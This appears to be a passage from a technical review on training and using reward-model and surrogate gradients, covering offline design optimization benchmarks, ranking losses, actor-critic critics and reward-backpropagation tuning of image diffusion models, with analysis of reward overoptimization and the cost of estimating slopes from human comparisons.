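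Every optimizer in these comparisons followed the surrogate's slopes. Best-of-n sampling uses only the scores, so the relevant result there is the more modest finding that slope training usually reduced value errors too, most clearly when there were few simulations to learn from.

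## Slopes inferred from recorded values and rankings

A developer who trains a reward model usually has a fixed set of human judgments, no slope labels, and no way to collect more judgments while the optimizer runs. Scientists face the same limits when they search for a better material or robot using only records of past experiments, which is called offline optimization. Some of their methods infer slopes from the recorded values. Others are meant to rank designs correctly, or to keep the search from relying on high predicted scores far from the data.

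### What two values reveal about the slope

Let a and b be two inputs, and move from a to b in a straight line, so that the position at time t is a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, f changes along the way at the rate ∇f · (b − a). Adding up these changes gives the total:

f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + t(b − a)) · (b − a) dt.

The difference between the values at two points therefore equals the average slope along the line between them multiplied by the distance. For a quadratic such as the answer-length example, that average is the mean of the slopes at the two ends.

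Preference comparisons also provide information about a reward model's slope. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on r(A) − r(B), which equals the integral of the slope along a path from B to A. If annotators prefer A 73% of the time, that integral should be about 1. Preference data therefore constrain the average slope between two outputs, as long as the outputs correspond to points in a continuous space. A single comparison suggests only the sign of that average, not its size.

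The average slope between two points can differ from the slope at either point. Answers of 200 and 400 words both have a quality of 8, so the average slope between them is zero, although the slope is 2 at one end and −2 at the other. Two values also give no information about slopes in directions other than the line between them. Forming more pairs doesn't help much, because n recorded values contain only n − 1 independent differences. A dataset of 10,004 designs yields about 50 million pairs but only 10,003 independent differences, whereas full gradients for designs with 60 variables would add about 600,000 numbers.

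### How MATCH-OPT works

Hoang and colleagues, who bounded the damage that slope errors do over many steps, used this identity to build a training method called MATCH-OPT. It has five steps:

1. Sort the recorded designs into bins by value, and draw one design from each bin to form a path of rising values.
2. For each pair of neighbours on the path, compute the surrogate's gradient at six evenly spaced points on the line between them.
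3. Average these gradients, giving the two endpoints half weight, and multiply by the displacement to get the rise that the surrogate's slopes imply.
4. Penalize the squared gap between this rise and the recorded one, and add the usual squared value error at each design on the path.
5. Update the network, repeat with other paths, and finally run gradient ascent on the finished surrogate.

The paths imitate the route of an optimizer, so training concentrates on the slopes that lead from poor designs to good ones.

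It is less clear why this should beat training on values. The identity also holds for the surrogate, so the rise implied by its slopes is the difference between its predictions for the two designs, apart from the error of averaging over six points. The penalty in step 4 is then the squared difference between the value errors at the two designs. Averaged over all pairs of designs, this is twice the variance of the value errors, while the usual squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error. A network can remove the average error by shifting all its predictions by a constant, so the two penalties have the same best fit.

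Any advantage must therefore come from details of the method, such as the greater weight MATCH-OPT gives to some pairs. The six-point average may also help, because it is inaccurate when the surrogate's slope varies sharply along the line, so the penalty may discourage ripples. Hoang and colleagues argue that many surrogates fit the values equally well and that matching gradients favours the ones with better slopes. But the recorded differences don't distinguish between those surrogates, so the preference has to come from the training procedure, not the data.

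### Scores on Design-Bench

Researchers usually test offline methods on Design-Bench, a collection of design problems with a hidden scoring function. Two of the tasks in the table below are to choose measurements for four-legged robots, 60 for Ant and 56 for D'Kitty. The others are to choose 5,126 neural-network weights that control a hopping robot, an 86-number description of a superconductor, and DNA sequences of 8 or 10 letters that bind to a protein. The training data leave out the best known designs. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark scales their true scores so that 0 and 1 are the scores of the worst and best designs in a larger hidden dataset, which means a proposed design can score above 1.

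The table compares MATCH-OPT with plain gradient ascent on a value-trained network and with conservative objective models. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the conservative method, which lowers the surrogate's predictions for designs far from the data. Each cell shows the score of the best of the 128 designs, followed by the median.

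| Task | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative objective models | MATCH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.271 / 0.130 | 0.885 / 0.557 | 0.931 / 0.611 |
| D'Kitty | 0.895 / 0.742 | 0.953 / 0.879 | 0.957 / 0.887 |
| Hopper | 0.780 / 0.089 | 2.270 / 0.379 | 1.572 / 0.393 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 / 0.641 | 0.565 / 0.414 | 0.732 / 0.439 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.954 / 0.510 | 0.968 / 0.652 | 0.977 / 0.594 |
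| DNA, 10 letters | 0.966 / 0.794 | 0.873 / 0.606 | 0.924 / 0.720 |

Plain gradient ascent badly overoptimized on the Ant robot task. None of the 128 designs it proposed scored more than 0.271, while the best design in the training data scores 0.565. MATCH-OPT avoided this, but so did the conservative models. Across all six tasks, MATCH-OPT had the best average rank of ten methods, whether they were ranked by their best design (2.8) or their median design (3.5). An evolutionary search that uses no slopes came second for best design, with an average rank of 3.7.

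Other methods beat MATCH-OPT on some tasks. Plain gradient ascent found a better top design for the 10-letter sequence and better median designs for both that task and the superconductor. Conservative models found a better top design for Hopper and a better median design for the 8-letter sequence. Slopes may be less informative on some of these tasks. A DNA sequence cannot change by a small amount, and Trabucco and colleagues scored superconductors with a random forest, whose predictions change in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

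Some of the scores are also uncertain. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) left out Hopper because of a known bug in the benchmark's code. When they ran MATCH-OPT's published code on the 8-letter task, its best design averaged 0.824 over eight runs, not 0.977. Plain gradient ascent reached 0.969.

For a reward model, the median design's score is more relevant than the score of the best of 128 designs. Picking the best by true score requires 128 measurements, which a developer relying on a reward model does not have. Users also see a policy's typical answer. In Tan and colleagues' runs, MATCH-OPT's median design was about as good as the best design in the training data on all five tasks. The largest gain over that best design was on Ant, from 0.565 to 0.587.

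### Slopes near the data, and with little data

Hoang and colleagues also measured slope accuracy directly, on a standard test function of four variables whose true gradient is known. They drew the training inputs from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The test inputs came from normal distributions with the same centre and variances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. MATCH-OPT's slopes were more accurate than those of a value-trained network at the three smaller test variances, but no more accurate at a variance of 1. The paper presents this as evidence that gradient matching is more reliable outside the training distribution.

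But a smaller variance puts the test inputs closer to the centre of the training data. Training inputs are typically 2 units from the centre. Test inputs with a variance of 0.1 are typically 0.6 units from it, with training data on every side, so the experiment tests interpolation. An optimizer that leaves the data moves outward, and testing that would require a variance above 1. Since the two methods tied over the whole training distribution, MATCH-OPT's advantage near the centre suggests that it was no better further out, and perhaps slightly worse.

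Inferred slopes also get worse as data become scarce. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a team that includes several of MATCH-OPT's creators trained a surrogate on up to 8,000 points of the same function, and its slope error rose substantially as they used fewer points. This weakness matters because true slope labels help most when data are scarce.

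The team's remedy, OptBias, adds artificial data. It fits Gaussian processes with slightly different settings to the small dataset, producing a family of smooth functions that roughly agree with the records. It then climbs and descends each function from the recorded designs and uses the resulting paths for gradient matching. The network learns starting parameters from which it can adapt quickly to any function in the family, then trains briefly on the real data. Fadhel and colleagues report that, with small datasets, OptBias finds significantly better designs than earlier methods. However, the additional slopes come from assuming that the true function resembles these smooth ones, not from new measurements. If the records contain a consistent mistake, every function in the family will reproduce it.

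### Ranking designs instead of matching slopes

Tan and colleagues argue that an optimizer needs a surrogate that ranks designs correctly, not one with accurate values or slopes. If the surrogate ranks every pair of designs correctly, its top design is the true best one, even if its scores are wrong. To test how much order matters, they trained five kinds of surrogate eight times each and evaluated them on good designs missing from the training data. The rank correlation between a surrogate's value accuracy and the quality of the design it led to averaged −0.10 over five tasks. How well a surrogate picked out the top designs correlated better with that quality, but still weakly, at 0.26.

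They then trained surrogates with ranking losses on 10,000 random lists of 1,000 designs each. The best loss, ListNet, converts the true and predicted scores in each list into two sets of probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities, and penalizes the difference between the sets. Among 22 methods ranked by their best design, ListNet had an average rank of 2.2, compared with 8.0 for MATCH-OPT, 9.5 for conservative models and 11.6 for plain gradient ascent. By median design, ListNet averaged 7.4, only slightly ahead of MATCH-OPT at 8.0, while another ranking loss, RankCosine, fell to 11.0.

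The ranking loss explains only a small part of the success. When Tan and colleagues used ListNet in plain gradient ascent, the score on Ant rose from 0.273 to 0.280. When they used ordinary squared error in their own pipeline, it scored 0.933, close to ListNet's 0.949. Squared error still scored above 0.91 when they removed either of the pipeline's two distinctive features, the random lists and the output rescaling. Most of the improvement on Ant must therefore come from routine choices, such as where the search starts and how large its steps are.

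RankNet, one of the ten losses compared, is the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models. Its average rank was 4.4, slightly worse than 3.9 for squared error. Reward models already learn from rankings, so these results give little reason to expect that ranking losses would improve them further.

Fitting comparisons can be less sensitive to a single wild measurement than fitting values. Tan and colleagues give an example with four measurements of x²: 1 at x = 1, 3.7 at 1.9, 4.5 at 2.1, and a corrupted −12 at 2. The least-squares line through these points has a slope of −2.1, although x² rises over this range. The larger x still has the larger measured value in four of the six pairs, and the Bradley-Terry penalty gives a rising line. The line that minimizes RankCosine here is a positive multiple of the least-squares line, so it also falls, although Tan and colleagues credit RankCosine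 with the same robustness as the Bradley-Terry penalty.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, refined the approach. Their distribution-aware ranking mostly compares a design from the top fifth of the data with one from the rest, so training concentrates on telling good designs from mediocre ones. Among seven recent methods on the same five tasks, it had an average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.6 for plain ranking and 4.0 for MATCH-OPT. These ranks exaggerate the differences:

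| Task | Distribution-aware ranking | Plain ranking | MATCH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.941 ± 0.013 | 0.940 ± 0.028 | 0.933 ± 0.016 |
| D'Kitty | 0.959 ± 0.006 | 0.951 ± 0.017 | 0.952 ± 0.008 |
| Superconductor | 0.506 ± 0.008 | 0.514 ± 0.026 | 0.504 ± 0.021 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.982 ± 0.012 | 0.824 ± 0.067 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.686 ± 0.056 | 0.675 ± 0.049 | 0.655 ± 0.050 |

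MATCH-OPT differs clearly from the ranking methods only on the 8-letter task, the task on which its own creators reported 0.977. Ranking surrogates also do not solve the problem of slopes if the optimizer is gradient ascent. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that unstable gradients can make a search fail even on a correctly ranked surrogate.

### The distance to the best designs

Lyu and colleagues define ranking error as the probability that the surrogate puts a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. Their Corollary 10 bounds it, with high probability, by a sum of this form:

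error on the training pairs + terms for limited data and model flexibility + L × (average distance from the best designs to the data + C).

L limits how fast the ranking loss can change as the designs change, and C accounts for how the data are spread out and how well they represent the poor designs. More data from the same region shrink the second term but not the distance. If L is 0.5 and the best designs are on average one unit from the nearest data, the distance alone adds 0.5 to the bound, which then guarantees nothing better than chance.

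This is an upper bound, so it shows where the guarantee ends, not that every method must fail there. Lyu and colleagues also saw the effect in an experiment on a function of two variables. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs, using squared error, plain ranking and distribution-aware ranking. All three made more ranking errors as the comparison extended further from the data, but distribution-aware ranking made the fewest at every distance.

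*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examines where a surrogate has to be accurate, starting from earlier proofs that accuracy on average is not enough for optimization. In one, Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer construct bowl-shaped (convex) functions with values between 0 and 1 that a model can learn accurately almost everywhere. Yet no algorithm given a practical number of samples can reliably find a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the samples almost never reveal the details that determine where the minimum is.

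Qian and colleagues prove that accuracy along the optimizer's own path is enough for some problems. For gradient descent, only the slopes have to be accurate. Suppose the true function is convex with slopes no steeper than G, the search region is D across, and the slope error is at most ζ at every point the search visits. With a suitable step size, the average of the first T points then has a value within

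(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum. With G = D = 1 and ζ = 0.1, this is 0.21 after 100 steps and approaches 0.1 as the search continues. The bound of Hoang and colleagues can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the step size stays fixed, but it does not assume convexity.

Nobody knows the optimizer's path before training the surrogate, because the surrogate determines it. Qian and colleagues describe MATCH-OPT's rising sequences as a stand-in for the path, and they criticize similar sequences for jumping between distant designs, which no real optimizer would do. Their own method builds paths from neighbouring designs, favours steps along the gradient of ten surrogates trained on values, and trains a generative model to extend the paths. Its average rank among 25 methods was 3.1, compared with 4.8 for a ranking surrogate and 8.7 for MATCH-OPT. Qian and colleagues say their theorem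 motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

### Lowering scores away from the data

Conservative objective models take the optimizer's path into account more directly. During training, Trabucco and colleagues repeatedly start from recorded designs and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. They then train the surrogate to give lower scores to the designs it reaches and higher scores to the recorded ones, while still fitting the recorded values. The loss is

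½ × (average squared value error) + α × (average score of the designs reached − average score of the recorded designs).

The final search also takes 50 steps, so it should stay within the region where training has lowered the scores. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to keep the difference in the second term below a fixed limit.

Conservative training uses no slope labels, but it changes the learned slopes. Limiting how much the score rises from a recorded design to the end of a search also limits the average slope between them, by the path identity. In the answer-length example, the line through the values at 100 and 200 words gives a score of 17 at 500 words, where the true quality is 5. Suppose conservative training lowers that score to 8.5. The parabola through this lowered score and the two recorded values peaks at about 360 words, where the true quality is 8.6, close to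 the maximum of 9.

The limit applies whether or not the true function rises. If quality had followed the line, stopping at 360 words would have given a quality of about 12.9 instead of 17. An exact slope label at 200 words would distinguish the two cases, since the slope there is 2 for the true parabola and 3 for the line. Conservative training can't distinguish them because it has no information about the true slope. Neither can sharpness penalties, which discourage abrupt changes in score.

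Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the network and with α large enough, the surrogate's scores for the designs the search reaches are on average no higher than their true values. This bound limits overestimation but doesn't guarantee good designs, since a surrogate that scored everything outside the data very low would also satisfy it. In their experiments, however, the true scores of the designs stayed high when the search ran longer. They also depended less on the number of steps than with plain gradient ascent, where true scores showed the usual decline.

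A developer could apply the same training to a reward model by lowering the scores of answers that an optimized policy produces. This requires no new judgments, but some of those answers may deserve their high scores, and the developer could identify them only by collecting some.

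## What a slope means for text and images, and which optimizers use it

An engineer can make a wing slightly thicker and see how the drag changes. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because it consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). But a reward model for text still has a gradient. Its first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers, and a backward pass can calculate how the score would change if any of those numbers changed slightly. It can do the same for the hidden states, the lists of numbers that later layers compute.

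### Slopes between words

An embedding's numbers can take any value, but very few combinations stand for text. The LLaMA language models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024), so each position in an answer has 32,000 meaningful points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nobody can judge an answer that lies between those points, so the true reward has no value or gradient there.

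Suppose an embedding is a single number e, with "adequate" at 0 and "excellent" at 1, and the true rewards of the two words are also 0 and 1. The reward models e and e − ½ sin(2πe) both give the right scores. At "adequate", the first has a slope of 1, but the second has a slope of −2.1, so its reward at first falls as e moves toward "excellent". The two models agree on every text, so no human judgment could show which slope is right. A slope label would also be tied to one embedding, because another reward model embeds words differently.

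A usable substitute for a slope is the change in score under a defined edit, such as replacing a word or adding an example. If y′ is the edited version of answer y, this change is r(y′) − r(y). People can judge both versions because both are real texts. But an edit can't be made arbitrarily small, as a change in wing thickness can, because a word is either inserted or not. Edits also interact, so their separate effects may not add up. If adding an example raises an answer's quality from 5 to 7 and adding a summary raises it from 5 to 6, adding both might raise it to 7.5 rather than 8.

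A 100-token answer has about 3.2 million versions that differ from it in one token. A single backward pass gives the embedding gradients needed to estimate how each of these edits would change the reward. The rough estimate for an edit is the dot product of the gradient at that token and the displacement from the old token's embedding to the new one's. In the example above, the estimate is 1 for the first reward model, which is correct, and −2.1 for the second. A developer could train a reward model to make these estimates match the measured effects of edits, but this would directly help only an optimizer that uses the estimates. For an optimizer that compares finished answers, r(y′) − r(y) itself has to be right, and a preference comparison between y and y′ already provides information about that difference.

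### Optimizers that use only scores

A policy's parameters are continuous even though its answers are not. Changing them slightly makes some answers slightly more likely, so the expected reward J(θ) = Σ π(y)r(y), summed over all possible answers y, has a gradient with respect to the parameters θ. Because ∇π = π∇log π, this gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)],

where E is the average over answers sampled from the policy. This is the policy-gradient estimator, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models.

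Suppose the policy has one parameter θ and gives answer A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and answer B otherwise. The derivative of log π is 1 − p for A and −p for B. If p is 0.5 and the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, sampling A gives an estimate of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and sampling B gives 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average is 0.25, which agrees with the exact slope,

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(r(A) − r(B)).

The reward model contributes only two scores. A model with the same scores but completely different embedding gradients would give the same numbers here. The slope is wrong only if the difference between the scores is wrong, so a preference comparison between two of the policy's own answers is already a label for this kind of slope.

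Practical versions refine the estimator but still don't use the input gradient. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) measures how much better an answer did than expected, and limits how much each update can gain from changing an answer's probability. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* by Liu, He and Li (2026) covers group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the standard deviation. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and −1.

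Best-of-n sampling uses even less information from the reward model, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Cubing every score would change the reward model's slopes but not which answer best-of-n picks.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give the policy a tiny slope. If A and B score 0.51 and 0.50 in the example above, the slope is 0.0025 instead of 0.25. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem using reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. With two answers, it equals p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between their scores.

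When the reward variance is low, both the reward model's score and the true reward provably rise slowly. The minimum time for a given gain scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible answers. Such an inaccurate model could be useful if, for example, it scored the best answer far above the rest but ranked all the others backwards. It would get exactly 2/N of the pairs right and still steer the policy toward the best answer.

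In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a reward model with higher variance could work better than training on the true reward. They also proved that the best reward model depends on the policy, because scores that separate one policy's likely answers may barely separate another's.

If slope training smooths the scores and narrows the gaps between likely answers, the policy may learn more slowly. True reward would then peak after more training steps, even if overoptimization was just as bad. Developers can avoid mistaking slower learning for a safer reward model by plotting true reward against KL distance, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of against training steps.

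### Controllers that follow a critic's slope

The outputs of a robot controller, such as the force at each joint, are continuous. Researchers often train two networks for such tasks: an actor, which chooses an action a = μ(s) in each state s, and a critic, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a). Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient of the actor's performance is the average, over the states it visits, of

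∇θμ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a), with a = μ(s).

The first factor is how the action changes with the actor's parameters, and the second is how future reward changes with the action, so the product does not include the value of Q itself.

Silver and colleagues also worked out when a learned critic can replace the true Q without distorting this gradient. The critic's action slopes must take a particular linear form and have the smallest mean squared error that form allows. Its values can be wrong by any amount that depends only on the state.

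The policy-gradient estimator becomes this slope-based formula as the randomness in the policy's actions shrinks to zero. With more randomness, it averages the slope over the range of actions the policy tries, and this average can be accurate even where the slope at each point is not. In the earlier ripple example with k = 100, the surrogate's slope is off by up to 3.14. If the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in the average slope is about 0.02. Sampling can therefore protect an optimizer from narrow ripples, but not from a broad error such as scoring flattery too highly.

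Most researchers kept training critics only on values, but D'Oro and Jaśkowski also trained one on slopes in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020). They proved that the error in the actor's gradient is at most a constant times the critic's average slope error at the actions the actor chooses.

They had no labels for the true slope, so they differentiated the critic's usual training target, which is the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the reward that follows from the next state. This requires knowing how the action changes the next state, so they trained a separate model of the robot's dynamics. Suppose an action a moves the robot from s to s + a and earns an immediate reward of −a², and the critic's estimate rises by 4 for each unit the robot moves. With a = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target's slope is −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6, so a slightly larger action would increase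 the target.

The MAGE method penalizes errors in both slope and value. Training on slopes alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions. On a set of simulated robot tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as three alternatives over the first 100,000 steps of experience. One alternative differed only in training its critic on values alone, so comparing it with MAGE isolates the effect of the slope term. In longer runs, MAGE matched the final performance of a standard method without a dynamics model, so its main benefit was needing less experience to learn. Training took about twice as long as with the value-only version.

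D'Oro and Jaśkowski measured slope error directly on a simulated pendulum, using exact dynamics and a fixed actor. MAGE's critic learned the action slopes accurately, while the value-trained critic failed completely. D'Oro and Jaśkowski found it surprising that value-trained critics still often produce good controllers. Continual retraining may be part of the explanation, because new experience can correct the critic where the actor exploits its errors, whereas a fixed reward model gets no such correction.

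MAGE also needs the slope of the immediate reward. When D'Oro and Jaśkowski replaced the known reward function with a network trained only on observed rewards, performance barely fell, so training on values alone gave good enough reward slopes, at least in these tasks.

*How to Learn a Useful Critic?* followed an earlier attempt, *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which proposed learning the value function and its gradient together. In contrast, *Compatible Gradient Approximations For Actor-critic Algorithms* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2024) avoids differentiating the critic because accurate action slopes are hard to learn. It estimates the slope from the critic's values at two points.

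### Image generators that follow the reward model's slope

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Each step is differentiable, and so are many reward models that score the finished image. If x is the image and θ the generator's parameters, the chain rule gives

∇θ r(x) = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓr(x).

The last factor is the reward model's input gradient, so slope errors affect the generator directly.

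*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind called DRaFT. It maximized the scores of an aesthetic reward model more than 200 times as fast as policy-gradient methods. Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps made the gradients explode, and backpropagating through only the last one worked better. An earlier method, ReFL, stops at a random late step and scores a prediction of the finished image. A third, AlignProp, can backpropagate through the whole denoising process, but *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) reports that doing so quickly overoptimizes the reward model and makes the generator collapse.

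A failed experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that an image reward model's slope can change rapidly. A variant of DRaFT adds noise to a finished image, removes it, and computes a new input gradient. When Clark and colleagues reused the original image's gradient to save computation, training became unstable. They suggest that the two images' gradients may differ too much. If so, K in the safe-distance formula is large, and true reward is guaranteed to rise for only a short distance.

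Generators tuned with DRaFT at first produced better images, then nearly identical ones. Clark and colleagues also used an image classifier as the reward model and trained the generator to produce images of other animals that the classifier would misclassify as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures.

Accurate slopes would not prevent every failure. In another experiment, the reward was how much an image changes under JPEG compression, which a program can calculate and differentiate exactly. Optimizing it too far produced harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms. The gradient was correct, but the reward left out most of what people want from a picture.

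They would not prevent collapse either. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that reward hacking, as overoptimization is usually called in this field, is unavoidable when a generator maximizes expected reward. Loss of variety is the clearest case, because a generator gets the highest expected reward by always producing the top-scoring image, even if the reward model is perfect.

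### Do input gradients make overoptimization worse?

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of tuning the image generator FLUX against HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on human preferences. Annotators then rated images for 500 prompts. The table gives the average HPSv2.1 score and the share of images rated excellent overall.

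| Method | What it uses | Reward score | Rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | No reward model | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | Input gradient | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | Input gradient | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | Scores only | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | Input gradient | 0.294 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | Input gradient of a score difference | 0.289 | 29.4% |

The first four tuning methods all raised the reward score while lowering the share of excellent images. DanceGRPO, which never uses the input gradient, did worse than DRaFT-LV and better than ReFL, so input gradients cannot be the only cause of this decline. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise shows saturated styles and lighting from both AlignProp and a policy-gradient method at similar scores. But *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) states that reward backpropagation makes reward hacking worse.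 Speed may explain part of the disagreement, because a method that raises the score faster also reaches the harmful range sooner.

Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, scores each image twice, once with a desired description such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesired one, and follows the gradient of the difference. HPSv2, for example, tends to favour reddish images, but if redness raises both scores equally, its effect cancels out. Direct-Align reaches earlier denoising steps in the same way but uses the ordinary score, so most of SRPO's improvement seems to come from using the difference as the reward. SRPO was aimed at realism and detail, which the annotators also rated, so the gain may be smaller for other qualities. Still, the result shows that removing a systematic slope error can help a great deal, even without slope labels.

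Other remedies limit how far the generator moves or change what it optimizes. Clark and colleagues found that shrinking the changes tuning made to the generator's weights worked best, ahead of early stopping and a KL penalty. They judged this by whether gains on one reward model carried over to another, not by human ratings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends optimizing several rewards together, although Shen and colleagues object that this balances opposing biases without removing them. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), the reward model keeps learning to tell generated images from high-quality reference images. This resembles the conservative training of Trabucco and colleagues, with reference images in place of recorded designs.

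A better reward model may also help. Some of the strongest judges write out their reasoning before giving a score, which usually leaves no input gradient. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the score probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter reasoning judge without writing out the reasoning. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities, gives a smooth score. The smaller model agreed with human preferences 88.6% of the time, against 89.6% for the larger one. Jin and colleagues then used the smaller model's gradients to tune an image generator. When annotators compared the tuned generator with the original on 400 prompts, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 41.3 percentage points. The paper does not tune the generator against a rival reward model or report human ratings during training, so the result does not show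 whether the better reward model delays overoptimization.

### Where slope labels could act

Slope labels could directly affect image generators tuned by backpropagation and controllers that follow a critic's slope. None of these image experiments used a reward model trained on slope labels, and full labels would be hard to collect, since each one would contain 786,432 numbers for a 512 × 512 colour image. Not every pixel direction matters, though, because the factor (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ removes slope errors in directions that the generator's parameters cannot produce. A label for a change that tuning makes, such as a slight increase in saturation, would therefore be more useful than one for random pixel noise.

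For language models trained with best-of-n or policy gradients, slope labels can help only by improving the scores. A developer could also use slopes directly, by proposing word changes from the embedding gradient and keeping those that raise the score. Better slopes would then mean fewer wasted proposals, as they did for Bian and Xie's optimizer, but the developer could still keep a bad edit if the score was wrong.

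## Slopes from human comparisons, edits and corrections

Annotators have no equivalent of the adjoint method, so they can't list how an answer's quality would change with each of its features. Developers have to infer slopes from what people can do, such as comparing two outputs, correcting one, pushing a robot's arm or moving a slider. Some of this feedback gives the size of a slope, some only its sign, and some only where a change would help.

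### What a near-identical pair costs

The direct approach is to change an output slightly and ask people which version is better. If the two versions differ by 0.1 in log-odds, the unit of Bradley-Terry scores, the better one wins 52.5% of the time. The standard error of its observed share of wins after n judgments is about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 1,600 judgments for the 2.5-percentage-point lead over 50% to equal two standard errors. If the versions differ by 1.0, the better one wins 73% of the time and fewer than 20 judgments are enough. For small differences Δ, the number needed is roughly 16/Δ², so halving the difference quadruples the number of judgments.

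In the answer-length example, quality is 6x − x² for an answer of x hundred words, and the slope at 200 words is 2. Suppose one unit of quality equals one unit of log-odds. The table shows what happens when people compare a 200-word answer with a longer one.

| Longer answer | Difference in quality | Longer answer wins | Judgments needed | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 words | 0.10 | 52.4% | 1,700 | 1.95 |
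| 220 words | 0.36 | 58.9% | 120 | 1.8 |
| 250 words | 0.75 | 67.9% | 27 | 1.5 |
| 300 words | 1.00 | 73.1% | 15 | 1.0 |

Small edits isolate the slope but require many judgments, while larger edits measure only its average over a wider range. These numbers of judgments are also only enough to establish the slope's sign. After 1,600 judgments of a pair that differs by 0.1, the estimated difference still has a standard error of 0.05, so the true slope could plausibly be close to zero or twice the estimate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the difference would take 40,000 judgments. With a budget of 100 judgments, the best choice in this example is to add about 45 words, which gives a typical error of about 0.6 in a slope of 2. Halving that error takes 16 times as many judgments.

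A better design is to compare a shorter version with a longer one. Answers of 150 and 250 words differ in quality by 2, so the longer one wins 88% of the time and the average slope between them is 2 per 100 words. This is exactly the slope at 200 words because the curve is a parabola. An abrupt drop in quality at 240 words would make the estimate wrong.

Each comparison also covers only one direction. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) combines many comparisons between the current input and nearby points in random directions. It finds the gradient direction that best agrees with the answers, assuming that only a few of the input's dimensions matter. Without that assumption, the method amounts to adding up the random directions after reversing those that made things worse. In 50 dimensions, about 80 error-free answers bring the sum within roughly 45 degrees of the true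 gradient. Human answers carry much less information, because a random step in 50 dimensions typically changes quality only a seventh as much as a step of the same length straight uphill. If the uphill step raises the log-odds of being preferred by 1.0, reaching the same accuracy takes about 10,000 human judgments, whereas an engineer with an adjoint solver gets the exact gradient with one extra solve.

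### Can people judge small changes consistently?

These estimates assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula however small the difference. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) discusses several ways people depart from such models: they change their minds during a long session, sometimes have no preference, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can fit such a cycle, because the score differences around it must add up to zero. When outputs are nearly identical, though, a cycle is only weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, since three coin flips would produce one a quarter of the time. Changes of mind are a bigger problem because collecting more judgments doesn't necessarily average them out.

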